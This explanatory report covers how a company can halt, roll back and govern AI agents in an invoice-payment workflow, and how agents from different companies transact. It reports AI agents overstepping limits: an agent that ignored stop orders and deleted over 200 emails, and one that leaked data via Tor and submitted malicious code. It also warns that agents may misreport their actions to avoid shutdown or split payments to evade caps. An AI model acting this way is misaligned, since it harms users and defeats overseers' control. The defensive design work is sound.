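The SEC also mentions that a very simple control was missing, a comparison of the orders leaving the software with those entering it. The manufacturer could similarly halt its agents whenever they have made more payments than they have received invoices. This would catch an agent that paid the same invoice repeatedly, though not one that paid the wrong amount once.

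### When exchanges halt trading

Stock exchanges have breakers that apply to all traders. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close halts all stock trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Separate rules pause trading in a single stock or fund for five minutes when its price stays at the edge of a moving price band.

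On 24 August 2015, the market fell sharply at the opening but not far enough for a general halt. The rules for individual stocks and funds triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 of them, according to a research note by SEC staff. Many of these were funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares, but they had trouble working out that value when some of the shares had stopped trading or hadn't opened. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a stock after a pause.

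If a breaker stops only the agent that maintains the supplier records, the payment agent may keep using outdated bank details. Each breaker therefore needs a rule for the agents that depend on the one it stops. The rule might have them wait too, or ask a clerk when data is missing.

The 7% rule halted the whole market on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, as the pandemic spread. These were the first halts since the rule took its current form. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. That is plausible, but nobody can know how those days would have gone without a halt, and the exchanges were reviewing their own rule.

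China's experience was worse. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index paused trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day. On 7 January, it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening and reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the system that evening, after four trading days. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the breaker doesn't explain the whole fall.

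The two Chinese thresholds were so close together that there was little time for anything to change between them. The manufacturer could make the same mistake by holding payments at €50,000 and halting the department at €55,000. The misread invoice would exceed both limits at once, making the payment hold useless as an intermediate stage.

### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

A trader who expects a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, which pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues model a market in which a breaker makes prices more volatile near the limit and more likely to reach it.

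Evidence from actual markets is mixed. David Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices in Taiwan accelerated as they approached the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower limit. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no such magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. A halt with a quick, predictable reopening may give traders less reason to rush, although the two markets also differed in other ways.

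Of the trading evidence, this research transfers least well to enterprise agents. Thousands of traders watch the same index and compete to get out first, but invoices don't arrive faster when a limit is near. Automatic reopening also transfers poorly. Traders can reconsider their orders during a halt, so conditions may have changed by the time the market reopens. An agent that resumes after 15 minutes with the same context and the same €124,000 payment will try to make that payment again.

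People around the agents could still behave like traders. An employee who knows the supplier limit is almost used up near the end of a day might push an urgent invoice through early. An agent whose instructions include the limit might split a payment to stay below it. The manufacturer could check for this by telling only some of its test agents the limit and comparing how many payments each group makes just under €50,000.

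## Stopping every agent and undoing what was done

An open breaker in the payment software keeps money from leaving, but it doesn't stop the agents, which can still read invoices, change supplier records and e-mail suppliers about payments that will never arrive. The accounts manager also has to stop every agent and everything the agents have started, and then repair the results.

### Why one stop order may not be enough

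Suppose that at 2 p.m. she tells the matching agent to stop. Three sub-agents that it started earlier to search old purchase orders keep running because nobody has told them to stop. Forty matched invoices sit in a queue for the third agent, which picks them up as usual. An e-mail to a supplier failed at 1:55, and the mail program will try again at 2:05. The bank will send a batch of payments at 4 p.m. on instructions it received that morning. Even if the matching agent stopped at once, work it contributed to continues for another two hours.

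A typed order may not stop even one agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out the AI agent OpenClaw on her e-mail. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she had asked it only to suggest what to archive or delete, and that she lost more than 200 e-mails. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the agent began mass-deleting messages while she ordered it to stop by instant message. In a post reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*, Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

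The agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue believed that the larger volume of the real one triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. In compaction, the software shortens earlier text to make room in the model's context, and an instruction can be lost. That could explain why the agent stopped waiting for permission, but not why the later commands failed. They may have failed because the model receives a typed command as more text. The harness may not deliver it until the current step ends, and the model may not follow it. Withdrawing the agent's access to the mailbox would have worked whether or not the model read her messages.

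The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed both problems in interim advice in August 2026. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency suggested repeating critical instructions during long tasks, but warned organisations not to rely on prompts alone. It also wants them to be able to "pull the plug" immediately. That may take more than ending the agent's process, so the NCSC recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the agent off from its model. Without its model, an agent can't plan another step, but a script it has already launched can keep running, so the network control matters too. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

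### A stop sequence for the invoice workflow

One command from the manager could start the following sequence. Software can carry out the first four steps within seconds, but the last two need people.

| Step | What happens | Why it is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new actions | The payment software, supplier database and mail server refuse requests from the agents, and no new agent can start | It works even if an agent ignores the order |
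| 2. Revoke credentials | The company cancels the agents' keys, open sessions and delegated permissions | An agent may have a route to a service that the block missed |
| 3. Signal every agent and sub-agent | Each one stops, and software ends any that are still running after ten seconds | Idle agents could resume work when the block lifts |
| 4. Hold the queues | Waiting messages and scheduled retries stay where they are | They would otherwise start the work again |
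| 5. List actions in flight | Staff list every request that has left the company without a final result | Some, such as the 4 p.m. batch, are still possible to cancel |
| 6. Verify | Staff check bank records, file storage and network traffic for further activity | An agent's statement that it has stopped is not proof |

Revoking a credential doesn't always take effect at once, because some services check permission only when a session opens. If the first block failed, an agent working at the earlier rate of 21 payments a minute could make 1,250 more payments with an hour left in its session, or about 104 with five minutes left. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends checking permission again for each request and using credentials that expire when the job is complete.

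The NCSC also suggests a proxy, a program that adds the credentials to each request without showing them to the agent. The manager could then cut off every agent at the proxy without worrying about copies of a password in an agent's memory. She needs her own bank login, though, because revoking a shared one would lock her out before she could cancel the 4 p.m. batch.

A sudden block can leave work half done. If the third agent updates a supplier's balance in one system and the list of open invoices in another, stopping it between the two updates leaves the records inconsistent. The list of actions in progress should therefore include unfinished changes inside the company as well as requests to outsiders.

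For the final check, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs, and warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. In an accounts department, simpler failures are probably more common, such as an agent reporting, without checking, that its sub-agents have stopped. Staff also have to watch for longer than the longest retry delay. If that delay is 15 minutes, a retry could still start after five minutes without activity.

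The sequence assumes that the manufacturer runs all four agents itself. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement singular governance, where one organisation has "unilateral reach over the whole". The bank and the suppliers are outside that reach, so the manager can only ask for their help with anything they have already received.

### Sub-agents, limited lifetimes and caps

In a recursive shutdown, a stop order passes from each agent to the sub-agents it started, then to their sub-agents, and so on. An agent reports that it has stopped only after all the agents below it have done so. But each agent depends on the one above it for the order, so if the matching agent crashes before passing it on, its three searches keep running.

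A more dependable method uses a list of agents kept by software outside them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that operators can't always see the sub-agents that an agent starts. They recommend a trusted registry, regular comparison of the registry with the agents actually running, and no access for any agent missing from it. With a run identifier on every agent, the manufacturer's software could stop a whole run like this:

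```
stop(run):
    refuse new agents and new actions for this run
    revoke the run's credentials
    hold its queues and scheduled retries
    repeat:
        live = all agents and scripts with this run's ID
        signal each one to stop
        wait 10 seconds
        end any that are still running
    until two searches in a row find none
```

Refusing new agents first prevents an agent from starting another one between the search and the signal. The search can still miss a program that lost its run identifier, so the company also has to look for unexplained processes and network connections.

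Limited lifetimes provide a backup that doesn't depend on a stop signal reaching every agent. Each agent gets permission to run for, say, five minutes, and software outside the agent must renew it. When the manager stops renewals, even a sub-agent that nobody has found loses its permission within five minutes. The software running the agent must enforce this limit, because a model might carry on after its time has expired. However, a failure in the renewal service also stops healthy agents. A shorter lifetime stops runaway agents sooner but lets briefer failures interrupt work.

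Caps limit how many agents there are to stop. If each agent can start b others and the chain can continue for d levels, one agent can lead to a total of

1 + b + b² + … + b^d

With b = 5 and d = 3, the total is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents, even though each agent stayed within a modest-looking limit. With b = 3 and d = 2, it is 13. A direct cap of 20 agents per invoice would be simpler to understand and enforce. If an unusually complicated invoice needs more, the software should refuse to start the next agent and alert a clerk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that every delegation from one agent to another have an expiry time and a record of who granted it, but they set no cap on the number of agents.

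### Hard stops and pauses

A hard stop ends the agents' programs immediately and destroys anything they held only in working memory, which might include the text the first agent extracted from the scan. A pause freezes the agents but keeps their memory, messages and queues, so an investigator can see what each one was about to do. A pause can also be limited to the affected invoices.

A pause is riskier if the agents keep valid credentials, because a software restart might start them again. The manufacturer should therefore block actions and revoke credentials for both a pause and a hard stop, and decide separately whether to end the programs. It should use a hard stop if agents continue to act after the block, or if freezing them takes longer than the company can wait. A pause is usually enough for a misread invoice.

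To keep the evidence trustworthy, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring human approval to delete audit records. The manufacturer should also copy the queues and the agents' saved states before restarting anything, because a restart can overwrite them.

In July 2026, monitoring at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. AISI declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations, not only the run that had caused the alarm. Because this was a research setting, delaying the other tests was probably less disruptive than halting a company's daily work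 would be.

### Who can stop the agents, and who covers the night

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC had already recommended in May 2026 that organisations decide, before deploying an agent, who can stop it. A version of the advice in New Business adds that these people should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". An employee who fears blame for a false alarm will hesitate while the agents keep working.

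An unnecessary stop does little harm in invoice processing, so the manufacturer could let any accounts clerk halt the workflow but allow only the accounts manager or her deputy to restart it. Where a sudden stop could do damage, as with server-room cooling, the company might let only trained operators use the stop control.

Keeping someone available to stop the agents is harder at night. The NCSC suggests running autonomous agents during office hours first, then extending to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The manufacturer could let its agents read and match invoices overnight but hold every payment until 8 a.m. This would cause almost no delay and remove most of the need for somebody to be awake.

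If payments do have to go out at night, a named person needs to be on call, with a backup if she doesn't answer within a few minutes. If neither answers, the software should block payments by default. Both people need a stop control that doesn't pass through the agents and that works from a phone, because they may be far from the computer that runs the agents. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, which sells security software, argues in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting".

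No UK law yet requires such a switch for AI agents in general. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, expects the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to include AI protections, particularly on reporting incidents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells access-control software, called for kill switches to be considered in the bill. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reports that Parliament had not passed the bill by May 2026, when the government confirmed that it would carry over to the next session. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down.

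### Repairing records, payments and messages

Once the agents have stopped, the manager can repair the damage. If the €124,000 went out before anyone noticed the mistake, this means rolling back changes inside the company and compensating for effects outside it.

| What the agents did | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Entered €124,000 in the supplier's record | Restore the old balance or add a correcting entry | Reports that already used the wrong figure |
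| Scheduled a payment that the bank has not sent | Cancel it at the bank | Nothing, if the cancellation arrives in time |
| Paid €124,000 | Ask the supplier to return €111,600 | A delay, bank fees or a refusal |
| E-mailed the supplier a payment notice | Send a correction | Anything the supplier did after reading the notice |
| Saved the wrong amount in an agent's memory | Restore or correct the memory | Copies in other agents' memories |

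Restoring a whole database usually undoes too much. If the manufacturer restores its supplier records to their 9 a.m. state, it removes the wrong €124,000 but also every correct entry made since then, which staff would have to enter again. A correcting entry changes only the wrong balance and leaves both the error and the repair visible to an auditor.

The agents' memories need correcting as well as the ledger. If the third agent has saved €124,000 as a normal amount for this supplier, a check based on past invoices might accept the same mistake next month. A restore might have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, but none of those had outside effects to repair.

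The order of repairs also matters. *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, describes a method for long database operations in which each step has a matching action that offsets it. If the operation fails, the software runs these actions in reverse order. For the misread invoice, staff would first correct the e-mail, then recover the money, then fix the balance. If they fixed the balance first, a restarted agent might see that the supplier owed €111,600 and deduct it from the next invoice while staff were asking for a refund. The supplier could then repay the same money twice.

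A repair can fail like any other action. The supplier may dispute the refund, or a clerk may send the request twice because the first e-mail seemed lost. Each repair therefore needs an owner, a record of its status and a check that nobody has already done it.

### How a restored agent can pay twice

Rollback can also cause a new error. Suppose a clerk approves a correct payment of €12,400 at 10:00, and the software saves the run as "approved, not yet paid". The bank sends the money at 10:01, but the software crashes before saving the confirmation. When it restarts, it returns to the 10:00 state. The payment still looks due, so the agent makes it again.

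*Safe to Resume?* (2026) demonstrates this in an invoice-payment workflow built with LangGraph. One approval led to two payments because the restored state contained no record of the first payment. The experiment triggered the failure deliberately, but an ordinary crash at the same moment could have the same effect.

Payment services often prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a unique identifier for each intended payment. If two requests arrive with the same key, the service carries out only one. This works well for an ordinary program, which can send the same request again after a restart, but a language model may write a different one. For example, an agent might give the reference "Invoice 8841, May delivery" before a crash and "Payment for inv. 8841" afterwards. Software that compares exact references would not recognize these as the same payment. According to *ACRFence* (2026),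 a bank accepts the retry as a new transaction when the restored model generates a new reference ID.

The same paper collects reports of repeated or wrongly reversed actions from 12 agent frameworks. They include repeated function calls in OpenAI's agent software and an undo function in the coding tool Cursor that reversed the work of unrelated agents. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed the repetition problem and said the framework's architecture makes it hard to fix. Google's documentation for its agent framework warns that rewinding cannot undo effects outside the program. These reports show that the problem occurs in common tools, but they don't show how often.

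The remedy is to have ordinary software, not the model, create the key. The manufacturer's payment software could build it from the supplier number and invoice number, and save it outside the agents' state before contacting the bank. After a restore, the software looks up the key and proceeds according to what it finds:

- If the payment went through, it gives the agent the saved confirmation and sends nothing.
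- If it sent the request but received no answer, it asks the bank what happened before trying again.
- If it never sent the request, it checks the approval and makes the payment.

The key should not include the amount. Otherwise, if the agent read €12,400 before the crash and €124,000 afterwards, the two requests would have different keys and both could go through. But without the amount, a genuine second instalment on the same invoice would look like a duplicate, so a clerk would have to authorise a new key for it.

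*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, likewise recommends that software record the results of all irreversible actions and, after a restore, reuse those records instead of repeating the actions. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey, or about 6%, offer any rollback mechanism.

The survey also warns that a rollback can bring back a permission the company has revoked. *ACRFence* cites a similar report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which single-use tokens reappeared after a restore. If the manufacturer revoked its agents' credentials at 2 p.m. and then restored the whole system to its 10 a.m. state, the old credentials might work again and a used approval might look unused. Revocations, approvals and payment records therefore belong in a separate store that a rollback doesn't change.

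### Stand-down drills

A company can test all of this before an emergency. Homeland Security Newswire describes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access to systems and ceased all activity. The agents need to be working together during the drill, because stopping them one at a time could miss the sub-agents and queues that keep a group going.

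The manufacturer could use a copy of its workflow with a simulated bank and 60 invoices in progress. Before giving the order, testers would start some sub-agents, fill a queue, schedule a retry and lose one bank confirmation. They would keep a list of the correct final state of each invoice. The results might look like this:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | From the order to the last action by any agent, script or retry | 11 minutes |
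| Actions completed after the order | Number and value, separating those already in flight from new ones | 7 in flight, 2 new |
| Work restored | Share of invoices in the correct state after repair | 57 of 60 |
| Time to restore | From the order until the remaining work can safely resume | 3 hours |

The agents may all have confirmed the order within 20 seconds, and the 11 minutes may come from one forgotten retry. Testers should therefore measure activity at the simulated bank, mail server and file storage rather than rely on the agents' confirmations. They should report the longest time to halt across several drills as well as the average, since one slow stop could cause most of the loss.

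In this example, the two new actions are more worrying than the seven in flight because they got past the block. Even with a perfect stop, the company might not have been able to recall the seven. The three invoices in the wrong state also need checking one by one. If one of them is a duplicate payment, the problem is probably in the restore, and a faster stop wouldn't help.

There appear to be no published results from stand-down drills on a company's communicating agents, so the manufacturer has no outside benchmark for how quickly it should be able to halt its own. It can set a time limit based on how much money it could afford to lose. At the earlier worst case of about €62,500 a minute, a company that could afford to lose €250,000 would have to stop its payments within four minutes. At least one drill should take place at night and without warning, with only the person on call and her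 phone.

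## Agents that belong to different companies

A stand-down drill tests only the manufacturer's own agents. Suppose a supplier stops sending scanned invoices and has its own agent send the details directly to the manufacturer's first agent. The amount now arrives in a data field, so a smudged decimal point can't cause a misreading. But if the supplier's agent took the wrong price from its own records, the first agent will accurately copy the wrong amount, €124,000, and the manufacturer can't see the steps that produced it. The manufacturer can still compare the amount with its own order and delivery record. It can also stop its own four agents, but the supplier's agent may keep sending invoices, reminders and even goods.

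### Who can inspect, stop and repair

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The accounts department is under singular governance, because one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow common rules, which they negotiate or accept from a mediator such as an online marketplace. In open environments, no rules bind both sides, and a company may not know who runs the other agent.

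| Tier | Who can inspect | Who can stop | Who can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The company can see every agent's messages, tool calls and changes | The company can stop them all | The company can restore all its own records |
| Shared rules | Each company sees its own agents and the messages that cross the boundary. A marketplace may see more | Each company stops its own agents. A marketplace may suspend any participant | Each company repairs its own records. The agreement covers goods and money |
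| Open environment | Each company sees its own agents and the messages they exchange with others | Each company stops only its own agents | Each company repairs its own records and depends on goodwill or the courts for the rest |

In an open environment, an error or attack can spread across several platforms, and no single operator can halt it. Reid and colleagues add that an operator who tried might not have legal protection for interrupting other companies' business. They advise companies to treat every unknown counterparty as untrusted. The manufacturer could, for example, let an agent answer strangers' questions about its products but give it no power to buy or sell.

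A company can also move to a different tier without deciding to. If a supplier's clerk lets an agent handle her email, the manufacturer's agents are then communicating with another company's agent, even though the manufacturer has changed nothing. A contract could require suppliers to disclose such agents, but an undisclosed one is hard to detect.

### A checkpoint at the boundary

The manufacturer and its regular suppliers have contracts, so they can agree on shared rules. Software at the boundary between the companies can then check each message before any agent acts on it. MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026) describes a prototype that includes most of the necessary steps. In it, a fictional retailer's agent uses A2A to buy 100 tents from one of four suppliers' agents. A working group of the alliance, an industry body for business software, built the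 agents on both sides.

The checkpoint first verifies identity and authority. The prototype confirms that the supplier's identifier leads to a real cryptographic key, that a trusted issuer signed its credentials, and that one of those credentials allows the agent to make commitments for its company. The supplier with the best listed prices failed these checks and never received a message. The software also compares each web address with an approved list before contacting it, because a valid signature doesn't show where a link leads. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recommends being able to link an agent to a person or company with legal responsibility. It notes that this identity need not be public, because access could be limited to authorised parties.

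Next, the software compares the message with the agreed terms, such as price, quantity, currency and delivery date. Reid and colleagues warn that even when both companies use the same form, a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to each, so they recommend that the agreement define such fields. In the prototype, both sides' software also applies the same rules about whose turn it is and which moves are allowed, so either side's software would refuse a counter-offer made after the deal had closed.

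Each company then needs a record that the other can't dismiss. In the prototype, each side signs a record of its own half of the conversation and chains the entries together so that a later edit is obvious. If the buyer's offer and the supplier's acceptance contain identical terms, the two records prove what the companies agreed. However, according to Reid and colleagues, a signature commits the signer to the accuracy of an entry but doesn't prove that the action happened, so a signed entry that reads "shipped at 11:00" could still be false.

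The software also holds any message that would bind the company beyond a set limit. It has to do this before the agent accepts an offer, since an order can create an obligation long before any money moves. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorised an agent to spend $20,000, then lowered the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent had checked its authority only at the start, so it closed the deal above the new limit. Because the seller was another company, the buyer's practical remedy was the marketplace's dispute process.

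An agent that negotiates with several suppliers at once also needs a rule about when to commit. Without one, the prototype's buying agent would accept the first suitable offer to arrive, so a supplier could win the order by having a faster network connection. The working group therefore had the agent wait for every supplier's final answer. In the standard run, it then bought at $91.68 a tent and turned down an offer of $92.24.

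If a breaker trips, the manufacturer has to tell the supplier which orders and payments are on hold and whom to call. The notice should go to a named person as well as to the supplier's agent. It should leave out the exact limit, so that the supplier's agent can't split invoices to stay below it.

### What A2A supplies and what the companies must add

A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. The table draws on two guides to it: Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) and *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) by AGNTCY, an open-source project that began at Cisco.

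| Need | What A2A supplies | What the companies must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Signed agent cards that reveal tampering | Which issuers to trust, and which agents may commit each company |
| Requests | A message with free text or data | A field that names the action, and the meaning of each term |
| Approval | A task can pause and ask for authorisation | What an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it |
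| Progress | Status updates and notifications | Who must respond to a halt, and how quickly |
| Cancellation | A request to cancel a task | What happens to goods, money and work already done |
| Records | IDs for tasks and related groups of tasks | What to sign, how long to keep it and what counts as evidence |

The approval feature is useful in a long chain of agents. If the supplier's agent needs permission for a €300 express delivery, it pauses its task, and the manufacturer's purchasing agent can then pause its own and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. But AGNTCY points out that A2A doesn't define what the permission covers. An agent must not assume that approval for one delivery also covers later messages in the same task, unless the companies or the credential's issuer have specified that it does.

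Requests are harder to check automatically because A2A has no standard field for naming the action, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the content. The companies can add such a field, but like anything else in a message between agents, it doesn't prove that the action is permitted.

Cancelling a task has limited effect. Google Cloud's *Method* page for cancelling a task states that, "if supported", the caller should expect no further updates, but it doesn't mention reversing any work. In Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documentation, trying to cancel a finished task returns an error. Each request also covers only one task, so after a halt the manufacturer's software would have to list its open tasks with the supplier and cancel them one by one.

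Adding suppliers also takes administrative work. According to AGNTCY, somebody usually has to register each agent with each partner's login system and manage a shared secret. With four agents and 50 suppliers, that could mean 200 registrations. A draft internet standard would let an agent identify itself through a web address its company controls, without registering in advance.

### A disputed order

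Suppose the manufacturer needs ten pumps at €1,240 each, or €12,400 in total. Its purchasing agent orders "10 units at the contract price". The supplier sells pumps in cases of ten, and its agent takes a unit to mean a case. At 9:00, the supplier's agent accepts the order in the same words and reserves 100 pumps. At 11:00, the warehouse ships the first four cases, and the supplier's agent sends an invoice for the whole order. The invoice is for €124,000, so the manufacturer's breaker trips.

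The breaker protects the money, but 40 pumps are already on the road and the supplier is packing 60 more. The manufacturer's software sends a cancellation request. If the supplier's agent marked its task as complete when it accepted the order, the request may fail. If the task is still open, cancelling it may stop the agent while the warehouse keeps packing pumps.

The signed records can't settle the dispute either. Both are genuine and contain the same words, so they prove that the companies agreed on ten units but not what a unit was. Terms agreed in advance could have prevented most of the damage.

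| Term | Possible rule | Effect on this order |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A unit is one pump | The supplier's agent made the mistake |
| Acknowledgement | The acceptance must state the number of pumps and the total price | The manufacturer can see "100 pumps, €124,000" at 9:00 |
| Cancellation window | For orders above €20,000, either side may cancel within four hours, and nothing ships before then | No pumps leave at 11:00 |
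| Escalation contacts | A named person on each side must answer within 30 minutes | If the goods have already started to leave, the supplier can hold the last six cases |
| Liability | The side that departed from the agreed meaning pays for returns | The supplier pays to take back three cases |

With these rules, the manufacturer would owe €12,400 for the one case it needed. If four cases had already shipped, the manufacturer would return three, worth €37,200, and the supplier would cancel the other six, worth €74,400. If the manufacturer's agent had ordered 100 pumps by mistake, the manufacturer would be liable instead. A 10% restocking fee on the three returned cases would then cost it €3,720, plus freight.

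The cancellation window helps only if somebody notices the error before it closes. If the supplier waited until 1 p.m. to ship and sent the invoice afterwards, a breaker that checks only payments would still trip too late. The manufacturer therefore also needs a limit on orders, which its software can apply to the total in the acknowledgement. The window also delays urgent orders by four hours unless a person waives it.

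The contract should also cover false trips. A supplier that stops production because of a mistaken halt may lose money, and it may want late fees if the manufacturer withholds payment on a correct invoice. Reid and colleagues also recommend that companies agree in advance on an arbitrator and a standard of evidence for high-value deals.

### What inspection costs in confidentiality

The supplier would have to examine its agent's trace to find out why the agent read "unit" as "case". The supplier may not want the manufacturer to see the trace, because it could also contain the supplier's costs, its lowest acceptable price or other customers' orders. The manufacturer has similar secrets, such as the most it is willing to pay.

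Even a single number can be hard to keep private. The buying agent in MACH Alliance's prototype could pay up to $94 a tent, but it explained its offers in prose, which could reveal a private figure. The working group wrote an automatic test that checks outgoing messages and the prompts given to the model for private figures. The test compares numerical values instead of characters, because the model once wrote a figure as "9.168k" and once used the wide digits found in East Asian text.

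A filter like this can't stop the other side from drawing conclusions. Reid and colleagues note that agents often reveal private information while being helpful, for example by explaining why they can't accept a date. A pattern of refusals and concessions can also reveal a price limit. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which models summarizing meetings between several parties leaked private information in roughly 40% of the summaries, despite explicit instructions not to. The study first appeared in 2023, so newer models may do better.

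The companies could routinely share only the messages that cross the boundary between them. In a dispute, an independent auditor could read the relevant part of each trace and report the cause without disclosing the rest. This protects both sides, but it is slower and costs money, so it makes more sense for a €124,000 order than for a €300 delivery.

Companies can sometimes share a conclusion without sharing the data behind it. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic certificates that could show that a buyer has enough money without revealing its balance. They also mention a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Sharing patterns helps find trends across many transactions, but it wouldn't explain one disputed order.

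### What is live and what is only a demonstration

Companies' computers have exchanged purchase orders for decades, but usually on terms that people negotiated beforehand. Live systems that negotiate mostly deal with people. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, and Reid and colleagues describe this as live at scale. People negotiate for the suppliers, so they can ask what the agent means by a word like "unit". Agents from HappyRobot negotiate freight rates by phone and email for companies including DHL, and the carriers' negotiators are also largely human.

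Payments by agents are further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases, and the merchant and banks can tell that an agent made them. This helps establish an agent's identity and authority, but it doesn't show that two companies' agents can agree on terms.

The Linux Foundation also claims in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* that enterprises use A2A in production. The number of organisations supporting the protocol is a poor guide to how many deals happen between companies, because a company can use A2A entirely among its own agents.

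MACH Alliance's prototype has agents on both sides, and its most useful result came from repeating the negotiation. In an early version without a competitive rival supplier, the buyer paid an average of $91.88 a tent over 20 runs and its full $94 limit in three of them. Each deal was within the rules, so a checkpoint would have passed it. In a later version, where models also played the suppliers, five identical runs all ended at the supplier's lowest price because the suppliers had no reason to walk away. The working group then gave each supplier private circumstances, such as how badly it needed the sale.

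The prices therefore depend heavily on how the working group designed the opponents, and are weak evidence about bargaining with a real supplier. The negotiation format was also a draft marked as unsuitable for production. The prototype required human approval for payments above $9,100, and between 53% and 64% of the runs with model-driven negotiation stopped for that approval. The prototype ended at payment, so it didn't test a dispute over goods that had already shipped.

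Salesforce's chief scientist and chief legal officer write in *The New AI Trust Architecture* that the frameworks and governance standards for negotiation between companies' agents don't yet exist. Salesforce sells AI agents, so it has little reason to exaggerate this gap, although it may hope to shape the standards. Chan and colleagues expect shared infrastructure to be harder to adopt between organisations than within one, partly because companies may choose incompatible protocols. They also note that tools for oversight and rollback are useful even if few others adopt them. The manufacturer can therefore set a limit and an approval point for its own orders before any supplier agrees to new terms.
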